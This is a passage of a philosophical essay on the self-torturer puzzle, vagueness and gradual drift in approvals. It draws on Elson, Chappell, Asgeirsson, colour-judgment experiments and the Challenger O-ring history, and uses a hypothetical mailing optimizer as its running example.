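White agrees that the fault lies in the series but thinks the theory is incomplete, because it does not explain when a permission applies. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation and the authorities advise people to leave for a few weeks. A philosopher writing an article could finish it just as well at home, but typing in the office is still one of the acts the project needs. Staying would be absurd. The obvious explanation is that leaving greatly benefits the philosopher's health and does no noticeable harm to the article. But by the same reasoning, the self-torturer should take the money every week. Portmore similarly complains that Tenenbaum and Raffman identify acceptable series but do not say whether to turn the dial this week. They would probably answer that often there is no more to say, but this will not satisfy anyone who has to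 approve or refuse the next increase.

White's own rule is that the self-torturer may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he adopted one. The self-torturer's mistake is to compare each setting only with the one before, so his baseline keeps moving. To judge which plans are reasonable, White tentatively borrows a test from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The self-torturer should go no further than the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If he cannot compare all the settings, he should consider only settings far enough apart to give a clear answer.

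We can apply this test to the company that overlooks the annoyance when two options differ by five messages or fewer. Starting from 2, it prefers 7 to every lower number. It does not prefer 8 to 2, because it notices the annoyance of six extra messages, and that annoyance outweighs the extra sign-ups. For the same reason, it does not prefer any higher number to the number six below it. White's rule therefore stops the system at 7, as would a start check with an allowance of five.

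White argues that a setting the self-torturer can no longer return to should still affect what he does now, because people are responsible for a whole course of action if they could have seen at the outset that some ways of continuing it would be foolish. In moving from 399 to 400, he is also completing a move from 0 to 400, and he has to be able to defend the whole move. The rule applies only if he knew enough to plan and nothing unforeseen has happened since. It is also of little use to someone who has already gone too far, since White doubts that we can say whether a plan to stop at 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than a plan to stop at 999.

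Chrisoula Andreou also judges an act by the larger course of action to which it belongs. As Portmore reports her view, picking up a tempting shot of tequila does not in itself serve a person's concerns, and whether it serves them well depends on the course of action it is part of. Portmore objects with the case of Imprudus, who could stop at 50 if he resolved to, but who won't resolve to and will go to 1,000 if he starts. If his first step is wrong because it would be part of going to 1,000, then he ought to stay at 0. But he also ought to go to 50 while resolving to stop there, and he cannot do both. Andreou might decline to judge the first step by itself, but Portmore says her view would then not answer Quinn's question.

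Portmore returns to something close to Quinn's answer. The self-torturer must resolve to stop at an acceptable setting before he risks passing them all, and he must not reconsider that resolution because of the temptation he made it to resist. He may reconsider if something relevant changes, including what he most wants. Someone who drifts to 1,000 without a plan went wrong by continuing after he should have made a resolution, which answers White's objection to plans. Portmore admits that someone who has resolved to stop at 50 would be better off at 51, but argues that he can get there deliberately only by responding badly to his reasons, which nobody ought to do.

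Portmore defends the rule against reconsidering mainly by appealing to intuition. That may not persuade Tenenbaum and Raffman, who see nothing irrational in stopping one setting later than planned. Portmore in turn asks why a self-torturer at setting 900, who cares only about money and pain, should care whether his next step fits a plan he never made.

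## Whether the self-torturer is a heap paradox, and where a maximizer should stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman's case against maximizing works only if the self-torturer's puzzle is more than a heap paradox. If it is a heap paradox, then "one more step is always worth taking" may be false, like "one more grain never makes a heap". A maximizer would then have an ordinary reason to stop somewhere and would need no special permission. Elson (2016) defends this answer in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*.

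### The shepherd and the cairn

Elson starts from an example that Richard Tuck published in 1979, eleven years before Quinn's. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. Each stone takes time and effort to find, and one stone can never turn a collection into a heap, so he loses nothing by skipping the next stone he could fetch. The same is true of every later stone, so he never begins. By late in the day he no longer has time to build a cairn, and then he really does have no reason to start.

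Someone who wants a restful night but also wants to stay up as late as possible is in the same position, since one more minute awake never seems to matter. Elson points out that refusing even the first step doesn't solve the problem, because a person who did that would never leave their bed.

Elson first considers a case without vagueness to find out what vagueness contributes. A second shepherd, John, gains 200 units of utility from building a cairn, which takes exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and John loses 4 units each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. He has ten hours, enough for 20 stones, and cannot stop once he starts. John should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. If he starts at once, he gains only 120, because he moves five more stones than he needs. If he starts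 half an hour too late, he moves only 14 stones, has no cairn and loses 56 units, which is worse than never starting.

John can find the right moment to start by maximizing every half hour. Waiting is better than starting at every point except the last moment at which he can still finish, and a maximizer who knows that a cairn takes 15 stones will recognize that moment.

Tuck's shepherd does not know how many stones make a cairn, perhaps because there is no such number. He relies on a tolerance principle, that if n stones form a cairn, n − 1 do too. Most theories of vagueness reject this principle. Twenty stones clearly form a cairn and five clearly do not, so on those theories some stone in between matters, even if nobody can say which. The shepherd therefore does not always do best by waiting. Elson calls the shepherd's predicament a practical sorites. A philosopher can call a pile of 12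 stones borderline and leave it there, but the shepherd has to either fetch another stone or not, and if he puts off deciding, he has in effect chosen to wait.

In the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that anyone cares whether a pile counts as a cairn. The shepherd wants to find his way, and the pile will either catch his eye or be too small to notice. Chappell allows an exception for whimsical wishes, such as a child's wish to be inside a cloud on a first flight. Chappell seems right about the shepherd, and his point makes the shepherd's excuse even weaker. Each extra stone probably makes the pile a little easier to see in bad weather, so the shepherd loses something every time he skips one.

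### Wanting a thing and wanting more of it

Tenenbaum and Raffman considered the heap objection in a footnote and rejected it. They said the self-torturer is asking at each setting whether a small increase in pain is worth the payment, not searching for the last bearable pain. Elson agrees that he isn't searching for that, since a sensible person would stop long before it. But the comparison between pain and money can have borderline cases too. The early increases are clearly worth the money, the late ones clearly aren't, and some in the middle are unclear.

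Elson therefore distinguishes two kinds of desire. A binary desire is either satisfied or not, like the desire to go to Churchill, Manitoba, and see the polar bears. An essentially comparative desire is for more of something, or less of it, with no level that counts as enough. Someone who would rather see larger mammals than smaller ones prefers an elephant to a polar bear and a polar bear to a wildcat, but no animal fully satisfies the desire. The shepherd's desire for a cairn is binary, although "cairn" is vague, while the self-torturer's desires for more money and less pain are both comparative.

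The difference matters most to someone who has already gone wrong. A shepherd who has left it too late to finish his cairn should enjoy his television, because part of a cairn is worth nothing to him, but a self-torturer who has turned the dial too far should still stop, because each further turn makes things worse. An instruction to win sign-ups "without pestering" can express either kind of desire. If the company writes it into the mailing system's score as an all-or-nothing condition, a system that is already clearly pestering people at 50 messages a month incurs no further penalty for sending 100.

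### Where the curve turns

Elson again begins with a precise version of the self-torturer. Each setting brings money worth 5 units of utility. The disutility of the pain is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting, so it grows by roughly a third with every turn. Elson chose these numbers for neatness, and any curves of a similar shape would work.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
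| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The turn from 9 to 10 adds 5 units of money and 4.3 of pain, while the turn from 10 to 11 adds 5.8 of pain for the same money. A self-torturer who maximizes at each turn therefore stops at 10, without a plan and looking only one setting ahead. At 15 his net utility would still be 1.9, and it would fall below zero only at 16. A start check, which compares his current position only with the beginning, would therefore let him go five settings too far.

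Nobody's real preferences are this exact. Elson supposes that the point where the extra pain begins to outweigh the extra money is vague, so the peak at setting 10 becomes a borderline zone. The corresponding tolerance principle is that if one setting does not maximize utility, neither does the next. If we start at 0 and apply this principle a thousand times, we conclude that no setting is the best place to stop. But utility rises at first and ends up below where it began, so it must peak somewhere. The principle is therefore false for at least one pair of adjacent settings, and "one more step is always better" is false too, so a person who maximizes correctly will not go on to ruin.

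An anonymous reviewer objected that this principle is less compelling than the one about heaps. Elson replies that people evidently find it compelling, or the puzzle would not trouble them. With a thousand settings, the borderline zone may also be very wide, and no single setting in it looks like the turning point.

Elson acknowledges that the argument assumes a theory of vagueness that denies tolerance, such as epistemicism or supervaluationism. He also sets aside the feature that made Quinn's story famous, that the self-torturer cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Pain is bad only because it feels bad. If a turn makes the self-torturer feel no worse, it is hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000, and Elson thinks nobody has yet fully explained this.

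Chappell had proposed an answer in a 2011 blog post, also titled *The puzzle of the self-torturer* after Quinn's paper. Chappell argues that two pains can feel different even when a person cannot tell them apart. If every setting felt exactly like the next, 0 would feel exactly like 1,000. Some turns must therefore add pain that the self-torturer cannot detect by comparing neighbouring settings, and he should allow for it as he would for any other hidden harm. One reader objected that Quinn's steps were too small for even a third setting to reveal them, but Tenenbaum and Raffman's proof rules that out. Another doubted that an undetectable pain could ever outweigh a noticeable gain. Chappell replied that the pain lasts for the rest of his life, so a tiny increase may add up to a great deal. This is a good reply if a person can be in slightly more pain without being able to tell, but some of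 the readers did not accept that.

### The average turn

Chappell returned to the puzzle in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) with an argument from averages. Suppose a hundred turns together bring more pain than a million dollars can make up for. Then the average turn brings more pain than $10,000 can make up for. If all the turns are equally good bargains, none is worth taking. If the early turns are better bargains, because money means less to a richer man or extra pain is worse for someone already suffering, then the hundredth is the worst and must be a bad bargain. On Elson's curve, each of the first sixteen turns brings 5 units of money. Those turns add an average of 6 units of pain, and the sixteenth adds about 24.

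If that is right, the hundredth turn is a mistake even for someone who will never get another offer. This conflicts with Tenenbaum and Raffman's Non-Segmentation principle, which lets the self-torturer accept any offer that comes alone. Chappell finds the combination incoherent.

A companion post, *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), removes the money, because a person's first $10,000 may be worth more to them than their fiftieth. Each day the self-torturer may turn the dial for a short burst of euphoria, but will then have slightly more pain for life. If a thousand turns would be terrible and every turn is alike, he should not turn the dial even once. A reader replied that the total value of pleasure may be limited, since no number of such bursts would make it rational to let one's family die by torture. If so, the turns are not alike. Chappell offered to replace the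 euphoria with relief from a daily hour of migraine. The arithmetic is sound if the turns are equal and one scale covers both the good and the bad. It leads to the same all-or-none conclusion that orthodox theory implies for the smoker. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that conclusion hard to believe, while Chappell sees no reason to avoid it.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about what the self-torturer wants. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he wants a relatively pain-free life, which is a vague aim. Chappell thinks he wants less pain, whether or not the result counts as "relatively pain-free". If it takes 20 small increases to reach the borderline of "relatively pain-free" and another five to cross it, a person with the vague aim might rather go from 0 to 19 than from 19 to 25, although the first change is three times as large. That preference looks absurd for pain, but it makes more sense where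 something happens at a threshold. A subscriber who is a little annoyed by each message may put up with 19 and cancel at the twentieth, and the company then loses the whole subscription.

### Gains checked one at a time

Asgeirsson denies that the self-torturer's puzzle is a heap paradox. In a heap paradox, people accept the verdicts in the middle of the row only because they accepted the previous ones. They call 5,000 grains a non-heap because they have already said so of 4,999. The self-torturer, by contrast, can weigh the money against the extra pain at setting 700 and find the turn worthwhile without remembering what he decided at 699. The principle "if this turn is worth $10,000, so is the next" sums up a thousand separate findings. Anyone who rejects the principle has to reject one of the findings, and all of them hold by stipulation.

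Changing the logic does not help the self-torturer either, because the self-torturer has a direct reason for every step. Zardini's logic blocks the chain of inferences in the heap paradox because the direct reasons run out there.

Asgeirsson contrasts the self-torturer with an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Mozart seems neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor exactly as creative. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and hopeless painter. A tiny improvement in Talentlessi surely can't make him impossible to compare with Mozart, and enough tiny improvements would make him as good as Michelangelo. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. In this argument we know only the first comparison directly and must infer the later ones, so Zardini's logic blocks it, just as it blocks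 the heap.

An argument by Larry Temkin, on the other hand, is similar to the self-torturer. Temkin holds that any painful experience is better than one that is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. If we begin with two years of torture and make this exchange forty times, we might end with a mild discomfort lasting about two trillion years, and each exchange will have seemed to make things worse. Yet most people would choose the mild discomfort, however long, over the torture. Asgeirsson thinks that Temkin's argument isn't a heap paradox either, because people judge each exchange on its merits. We then have to give up either one of these judgements or the transitivity of "better than".

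Asgeirsson also notes an awkward consequence of Elson's view, that a self-torturer at setting 999 ought to refuse $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. On that view, the extra pain at that point on the curve far outweighs the money.

### What the score leaves out

Asgeirsson's argument depends on every turn being a real gain. That is impossible if utility is a single running total, as Voorhoeve and Binmore's example of Alice showed. So at each setting the self-torturer must be checking something other than the total he regrets at the end. Quinn, Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer that he has no such total. But an optimizer always has some kind of score, and we can ask what goes into it.

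Suppose each message the mailing system sends is worth 1 to the company, and the annoyance to subscribers from n messages a month subtracts n²/40. The net value is 1.9 at 2 messages, reaches its peak of 10 at 20 messages, returns to zero at 40 and falls to −150 at 100. A system that maximizes this net value gains 0.025 by going from 19 to 20 and would lose 0.025 by going from 20 to 21, so it stops at 20, much as Elson's self-torturer stops at 10.

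Now suppose the system counts only the value of its messages. Each increase earns exactly 1, which the company can verify from its records, and the system ends at 100 messages. Scoring annoyance as well may not change this if the company measures it one step at a time. For example, the company might ask people each month how much more annoyed they are than the month before, using a survey that misses any increase smaller than 5. The largest single increase, from 99 messages to 100, adds 4.975, so the survey never detects a change, although annoyance rises by 249.9 in all.

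Asgeirsson's description fits both systems well. Each finds a gain at every step without inferring anything from the step before, so teaching either one that tolerance principles are false would be useless. Elson is right about an optimizer that scores what the company actually wants. Most of the danger comes from optimizers that score a stand-in for it, or score one step at a time. These can reach 100 whether or not the puzzle is a heap paradox. The second system would improve if the survey asked people to compare the present with the original 2 messages a month. It would then detect the annoyance at 15 messages, before the net value begins to fall.

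No company has a formula like n²/40, and an instruction not to pester anyone does not give one, so somebody has to choose where to stop without knowing the true curve.

### Stopping in the borderline zone or short of it

Elson suggests that the self-torturer stop anywhere in the borderline zone. If he stops before it, he could definitely have done better by going on, and if he stops after it, he has definitely gone too far. If he stops inside it, it is unsettled whether he has done the best he could, which is better than definitely having failed. No point in the zone is definitely better than any other, so he should just pick one. Elson thus gets roughly the result that Tenenbaum and Raffman wanted, with several acceptable places to stop, but within orthodox theory.

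The suggestion works only if the agent stays where it stopped, just as a company that picks one of several equally good caps has to keep to it. An agent that chooses again every week can drift out of the zone without leaving at any definite moment, because the zone's edge is blurred. The agent needs to choose something like Quinn's stopping point in advance.

Elson mentions an exception to the principle behind this rule. If one option definitely yields 80 and another leaves it unsettled whether we get 100 or 10, we should take the 80. He doubts that this exception applies to the self-torturer, but his own curve suggests it might. Stopping five settings before the peak loses 11.7 units, while stopping five after it loses 30.6. For ten settings, the losses are about 34 and 238. A person who is unsure where the peak lies, and is as likely to guess too high as too low, should therefore aim below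 their best guess.

The case for caution is even stronger when the aim is binary and a lot depends on it. Suppose a shepherd with John's costs and rewards thinks the smallest cairn is equally likely to need 11, 12, 13, 14 or 15 stones. With 15 stones he is certain of a cairn and earns 140. With 14 he saves 4 units of effort but has a one-in-five chance of losing 200, so his expected payoff falls to 104, and it is lower still with fewer stones. He therefore maximizes expected utility by using 15 stones, the smallest number he is sure is enough. This calculation treats vagueness as ignorance, as an epistemicist would, but a supervaluationist could reach the same conclusion through Elson's exception.

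A company running the mailing system could reasonably stop at 15 or 20 messages if it is only balancing sign-ups against annoyance. If it has promised regulators not to pester anyone, it should stay below 10, where the messages clearly don't amount to pestering. It cannot say exactly where the clear cases end, but this matters less than it did at higher numbers, because choosing 8 when it could have had 9 loses only the sign-ups from one message.

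### Drawing a line and keeping it

With a margin, somebody must still judge each time whether the next case is clear. A fixed line removes that judgement. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) discusses such lines in connection with slippery-slope arguments, which oppose a harmless first step because of where it may lead. He separates two objections that people run together. The first is that something horrible lies at the bottom of the slope. For example, if the law allows experiments on fertilized human ova for a limited period, opponents fear that the period will grow until it covers developed embryos. The second is that there is a slope at all, so any stopping place on it will be arbitrary.

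The complaint about arbitrariness is fairly weak in practice. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the debate, gives the standard example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that doesn't justify having no limit, since any number that is roughly right will do.

The law review article *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* uses rational choice to pose a harder challenge to people who worry about the bottom of the slope. If the early decisions are good and a later one is bad, why not make the early ones and refuse the later one when it comes? John could do that, because he knows that a cairn takes 15 stones and nothing during the day will change this. But earlier steps often change how people judge later ones. The survey quotes Williams on the forger Han van Meegeren, who passed off his own paintings as Vermeers. The forgeries got worse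 and worse, yet experts went on accepting them because they were unknowingly using a step check, comparing each new painting with a group of "Vermeers" that already contained the earlier fakes. It became obvious how bad the fakes were only when someone removed them all from the group.

A limit can drift in the same way. A reviewer used to 5 messages may set a firm limit of 10 and, once 10 is normal, promise just as sincerely to stop at 15. The reviewer therefore has to prevent themselves from raising the limit later, perhaps by requiring the consent of someone who has not followed the gradual increase.

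It also helps to put the line somewhere conspicuous. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice people would settle on without discussion because it stands out. "Once a week" stands out more than "17 messages a month". A reviewer asked for a fifth weekly message that month can reply that if once a week is not the limit, no other limit will be easier to defend. The question then becomes whether to have a limit at all, rather than whether to allow one extra message, which never seems worth a fight. Such lines, sometimes called Schelling fences, work even if the number is slightly wrong, as long as people believe that the alternative is to keep moving the line.

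A fixed line has drawbacks that a margin does not. Asgeirsson reports an argument by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott about a law requiring prosecution "within a reasonable time". If each defendant in a row waits a day longer than the last, a court will have to treat two nearly identical people differently at some point, which seems arbitrary. But an exact deadline may be arbitrary in another way, by ignoring factors that matter to the law's purpose, such as how complicated a case is. Similarly, a cap of one mailing a week would stop the company from warning subscribers about a security breach the day after a newsletter.

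The constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude AI models in January 2026 combines judgement with fixed rules. Most of it describes considerations for Claude to weigh, but it also contains "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do, and tries to explain the reasons for them. In announcing the constitution, Anthropic said that bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and that it uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours, but that people and models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. Predictability, transparency and testability are reasons to have a line even if nobody ever approaches it by small steps. The slippery-slope argument is instead that each exception makes the next easier to allow. Testability also helps against drift, because anyone can check whether a system has sent more than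 12 messages this month, whereas a reviewer who has to decide whether 13 would be pestering relies on a judgement that the first 12 may already have shifted.

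## How people judge a long series of small changes

People often enforce an intention by approving changes one at a time, so it matters whether earlier approvals shift their later judgements. Philosophers have mostly discussed this through the thought experiment of the heap. Égré observes in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* that they used little empirical evidence, although psychologists had long studied how people classify things and tell them apart. A few experiments have since led people through a sorites series or something like one.

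### Colours in order

Raffman and the psychologists Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown tested the idea that changing a verdict is like switching between two ways of seeing an ambiguous picture. They showed people colour patches that ran from blue to green in small steps, then reversed the order once a person had switched from "blue" to "green". On the way back, people went on saying "green" for some patches they had just called "blue", a lag that psychologists call hysteresis. Someone who first said "green" at patch 25, for example, might also call 24, 23 and 22 green before returning to "blue" at 21.

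Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for the same lag with squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They tested whether people would keep their starting category for longer than they would when moving in the other direction. Instead, people left it early, an effect the paper calls enhanced contrast or negative hysteresis. For example, someone moving up from the blue end might start saying "green" at patch 21, while someone moving down from the green end might start saying "blue" at patch 25. The effect appeared when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one name, but not when they matched colours. This suggests that it comes from how people use the words rather than from how the colours look.

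The two results are compatible, because people may be quick to leave a category and slow to return to it. If reviewers of the mailing system behaved this way, one who started at 2 messages would refuse sooner than one who came down from 100, and would then keep refusing. This is mildly reassuring, but participants in a colour experiment earn nothing by continuing to the next patch, and a laboratory session is much shorter than eight years of monthly approvals.

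Both experiments support the contextualists' claim that a verdict depends on the route as well as the case. They also show people violating supervenience, the assumption in the all-or-none proof that the same stimulus always gets the same response. Early switching is harder to explain with Kamp's theory, in which each accepted statement makes the next one easier to accept. The logic of strict and tolerant truth can accommodate it if people drop a word as soon as it stops being strictly true. With the line at 19, a reviewer going up would stop saying "acceptable" after 18, and one coming down would stop saying "not acceptable" after 21. They would then give opposite verdicts on 19 and 20, as people did with the colours.

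Epistemicism and supervaluationism are theories about what makes a statement true, so order effects do not count for or against them. Raffman nevertheless argues in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* that if colours are the properties that ordinary colour words name, and the use of those words shows these order effects, then colours cannot be physical or otherwise objective. An epistemicist would reply that people's answers change while the boundary stays fixed, and the data cannot rule this out.

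### Auditors and jars of pennies

For years the best-known evidence about approving gradual change came from four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). Participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money in it. To approve, they signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10 per cent of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds.

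| Experiment | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, approvers paid 4 per cent of each estimate they approved | 52% | 24% |
| Study 3, same payment | 56% | 32% |
| Study 3, fixed payment | 31% | 16% |
| Study 4, approvers paid $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 1, a computer checked one verdict in ten, and participants were fined $5 if it caught them approving a false estimate. Approving an estimate of $14 earned 56 cents and led to an average fine of 50 cents, so a participant who cared only about money had a slight reason to approve everything. Both groups had the same incentive, so it cannot explain the gap between them. In Study 2, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and estimated the amount of money themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's averaged $10.23, which suggested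 that the small steps had changed what people believed as well as what they were willing to approve.

These results no longer deserve any weight. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report who collected and holds the data for their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Max Bazerman, the only other author, has never had the raw data. In a statement dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The *Atlantic* article *The Fraudulent Science of Success* describes an internal Harvard report that found Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. The 2009 paper is not among them, and Gino denies wrongdoing.

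People may still judge gradual and sudden changes differently, despite the failed replication. The design was also an imperfect test of vagueness, because the approvers had a sharp rule that an estimate broke if it was more than 10 per cent above the true amount. The gradual estimates broke this rule from round 4, at $11.21. The participants had difficulty judging how much money was in the jar, whereas a reviewer of the mailing system knows the exact number of messages but has an unclear standard.

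Other experiments concern people's own conduct. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. By contrast, PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) reports, from four studies of bribery, that the path to corruption may sometimes be "a steep cliff instead of a slippery slope". Both findings may be right, since cheating on a worksheet and paying a bribe are different temptations, but neither shows how a third person would judge the steps.

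### When clear cases become rare

A reviewer's standard may also shift because the mixture of cases changes, even if the cases come in no particular order. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 21 students to say whether each of a thousand dots was blue. The dots appeared one at a time, in colours between very purple and very blue. For some students, the share of blue dots fell after the first 200, from half to 6 per cent. These students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Students who saw a steady mixture did not change how they judged the dots.

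People still showed the effect when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were told to be consistent, even if they were paid for following that instruction. It also appeared whether the blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and when they judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

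A reviewer who seldom sees a clear case of pestering might therefore become stricter about borderline cases, which would help restrain the mailing system. But when Levari and colleagues reversed the experiment and made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. This direction is more worrying for drift, because as the system's requests climb, the reviewer sees more cases of pestering, and 20 messages may start to look moderate beside requests for 50.

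Psychologists had found that when weapons are rare, people searching airport X-ray images miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. This seemed to contradict the 2018 study, in which the category "blue" widened as blue dots became rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference. In a preregistered online experiment, people judged blue and purple dots both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. Blue dots fell abruptly from 50 to 10 per cent of the total. Among the 51 people in the analysis, the category "blue" widened without feedback and narrowed with it.

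Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say it less. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave the same pattern when the session without feedback came first. When the session with feedback came first, people kept the cautious standard they had learned in it, and their category did not widen in the next session. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a larger study of pictures of skin lesions, also reports effects of feedback and prevalence that persist from one set of cases to the next.

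This matters most where the thing to be detected is very rare. Targets make up well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search studies by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026). Feedback here changed the direction in which people's standards shifted but did not stop the shift. Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer, which Lyu and colleagues defined by dividing the range of colours at its midpoint. A company would have to set its own cutoff before it could tell its reviewer whether 17 messages counted as pestering.

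Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review a possible explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent cases. If most of the recent dots are very purple, a middling dot ranks as one of the bluest. Levari (2022) supported the theory by finding that the effect shrinks or disappears if the range of the rare category expands at the same time. But the theory does not explain why the effect seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's.

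Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on a similar task, and its judgments shifted in the opposite direction from those of people who received no feedback. When one category became rare, the network correctly identified only 61 per cent of the items in that category, but nearly all of those in the common one. The network had learned from correct labels, so it may be closer to Lyu's participants with feedback than to Levari's students. A company that trained a program on its reviewers' past verdicts could not assume that the program's standard would shift as the reviewers' did.

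### The O-rings of the *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Field joints connected the main segments of a booster, and the nozzle joint connected the lowest segment to the exhaust nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches (7.1 mm) thick, were supposed to seal each joint. The joints were designed so that hot gas would never reach the O-rings, but it had damaged them on many earlier flights. The commission's 1986 report gives the depth of the damage.

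| Launch | Deepest erosion in a field joint (inches) | Deepest erosion in a nozzle joint (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1981 | 0.053 | None |
| 3 February 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 30 August 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 24 January 1985 | 0.038 | None |
| 12 April 1985 | None | 0.068 |
| 29 April 1985 | None | 0.171 |

After the February 1984 flight, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so the company concluded that the damage was no reason to stop flying. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found that gas had blown soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and Thiokol judged this acceptable too. On the flight of 29 April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum,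 and the gas also damaged the secondary ring. In response, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, placed a formal constraint on further launches that July. Its project manager waived the constraint for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to how engineers used their tests. A ring had failed when cut to a depth of one radius. Erosion on one flight reached only a third of that depth, so the engineers spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that a safety factor applies to a design that works as intended, and the ring was not supposed to erode at all. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

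The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers and managers responsible for the booster joint repeatedly found unexpected damage, acknowledged the risk, analysed it and formally accepted it. After a successful flight, they judged the next case partly against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan argues that they followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Each warning looked weak or ambiguous when it arrived, although the full record looks alarming in hindsight.

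The sociologist Charles Perrow replied, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan puts too much weight on culture and too little on power. Events the night before the launch partly support him. The forecast was for severe cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled their engineers. At least some of those engineers had not come to regard the damage as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failure of the joint could kill people.

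The measurements also only partly fit the story of gradual drift. Erosion in the nozzle joints got deeper, but the failure of a field joint destroyed *Challenger*, and the worst field-joint erosion on record dated from the shuttle's second flight. The last step was also large. The commission estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C), 25 degrees Fahrenheit below the previous coldest. The engineers noticed this sudden change and objected to it in a way they had not objected to most of the earlier damage. Past approvals still hurt their case, because the company had already accepted the results of a flight at 53°F and the engineers could not show exactly at what temperature the danger began. Drift in what people accepted and pressure from managers probably both contributed.

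A start check would have caught the problem on the shuttle's second flight, when the rings eroded, because the original design allowed for no erosion. The shuttle might then have stayed on the ground for a long time, which is the usual drawback of such a check. The check would still not have revealed the effect of cold. That required comparing all the flights, including the undamaged ones, which the engineers' charts that night did not do. The commission found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged rings, while every colder launch did.

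*Challenger* is also an unusual case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept many small departures from a design that never cause any harm, and few people write about them. NASA had also grown used to pieces of foam breaking off and striking the shuttle before it lost *Columbia* in 2003. This shows that the pattern can recur, but two accidents are not enough to estimate how often it ends badly.

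### Seeing only the last step

All of these people could compare a new step with more than the one just before it. The colour judges remembered earlier patches, and NASA's reviewers had records of earlier flights. A reviewer who sees only last month's number and this month's request cannot make that comparison, and so is worse off. These studies did not vary how much of the history people could see, so further experiments are needed to measure how much seeing more of it helps.

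A direct test would take three groups of reviewers through the same gradual series and pay them to approve each step, to imitate the company's incentive to gain sign-ups. One group would see only the previous state, another only the original, and the third the whole history. A fourth group would see the final state without going through the series. If the group with the whole history still approved far more than the fourth group, keeping records would not be enough, and the company would need a reviewer who had not approved the earlier steps.

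## Machine training that limits the size of each step

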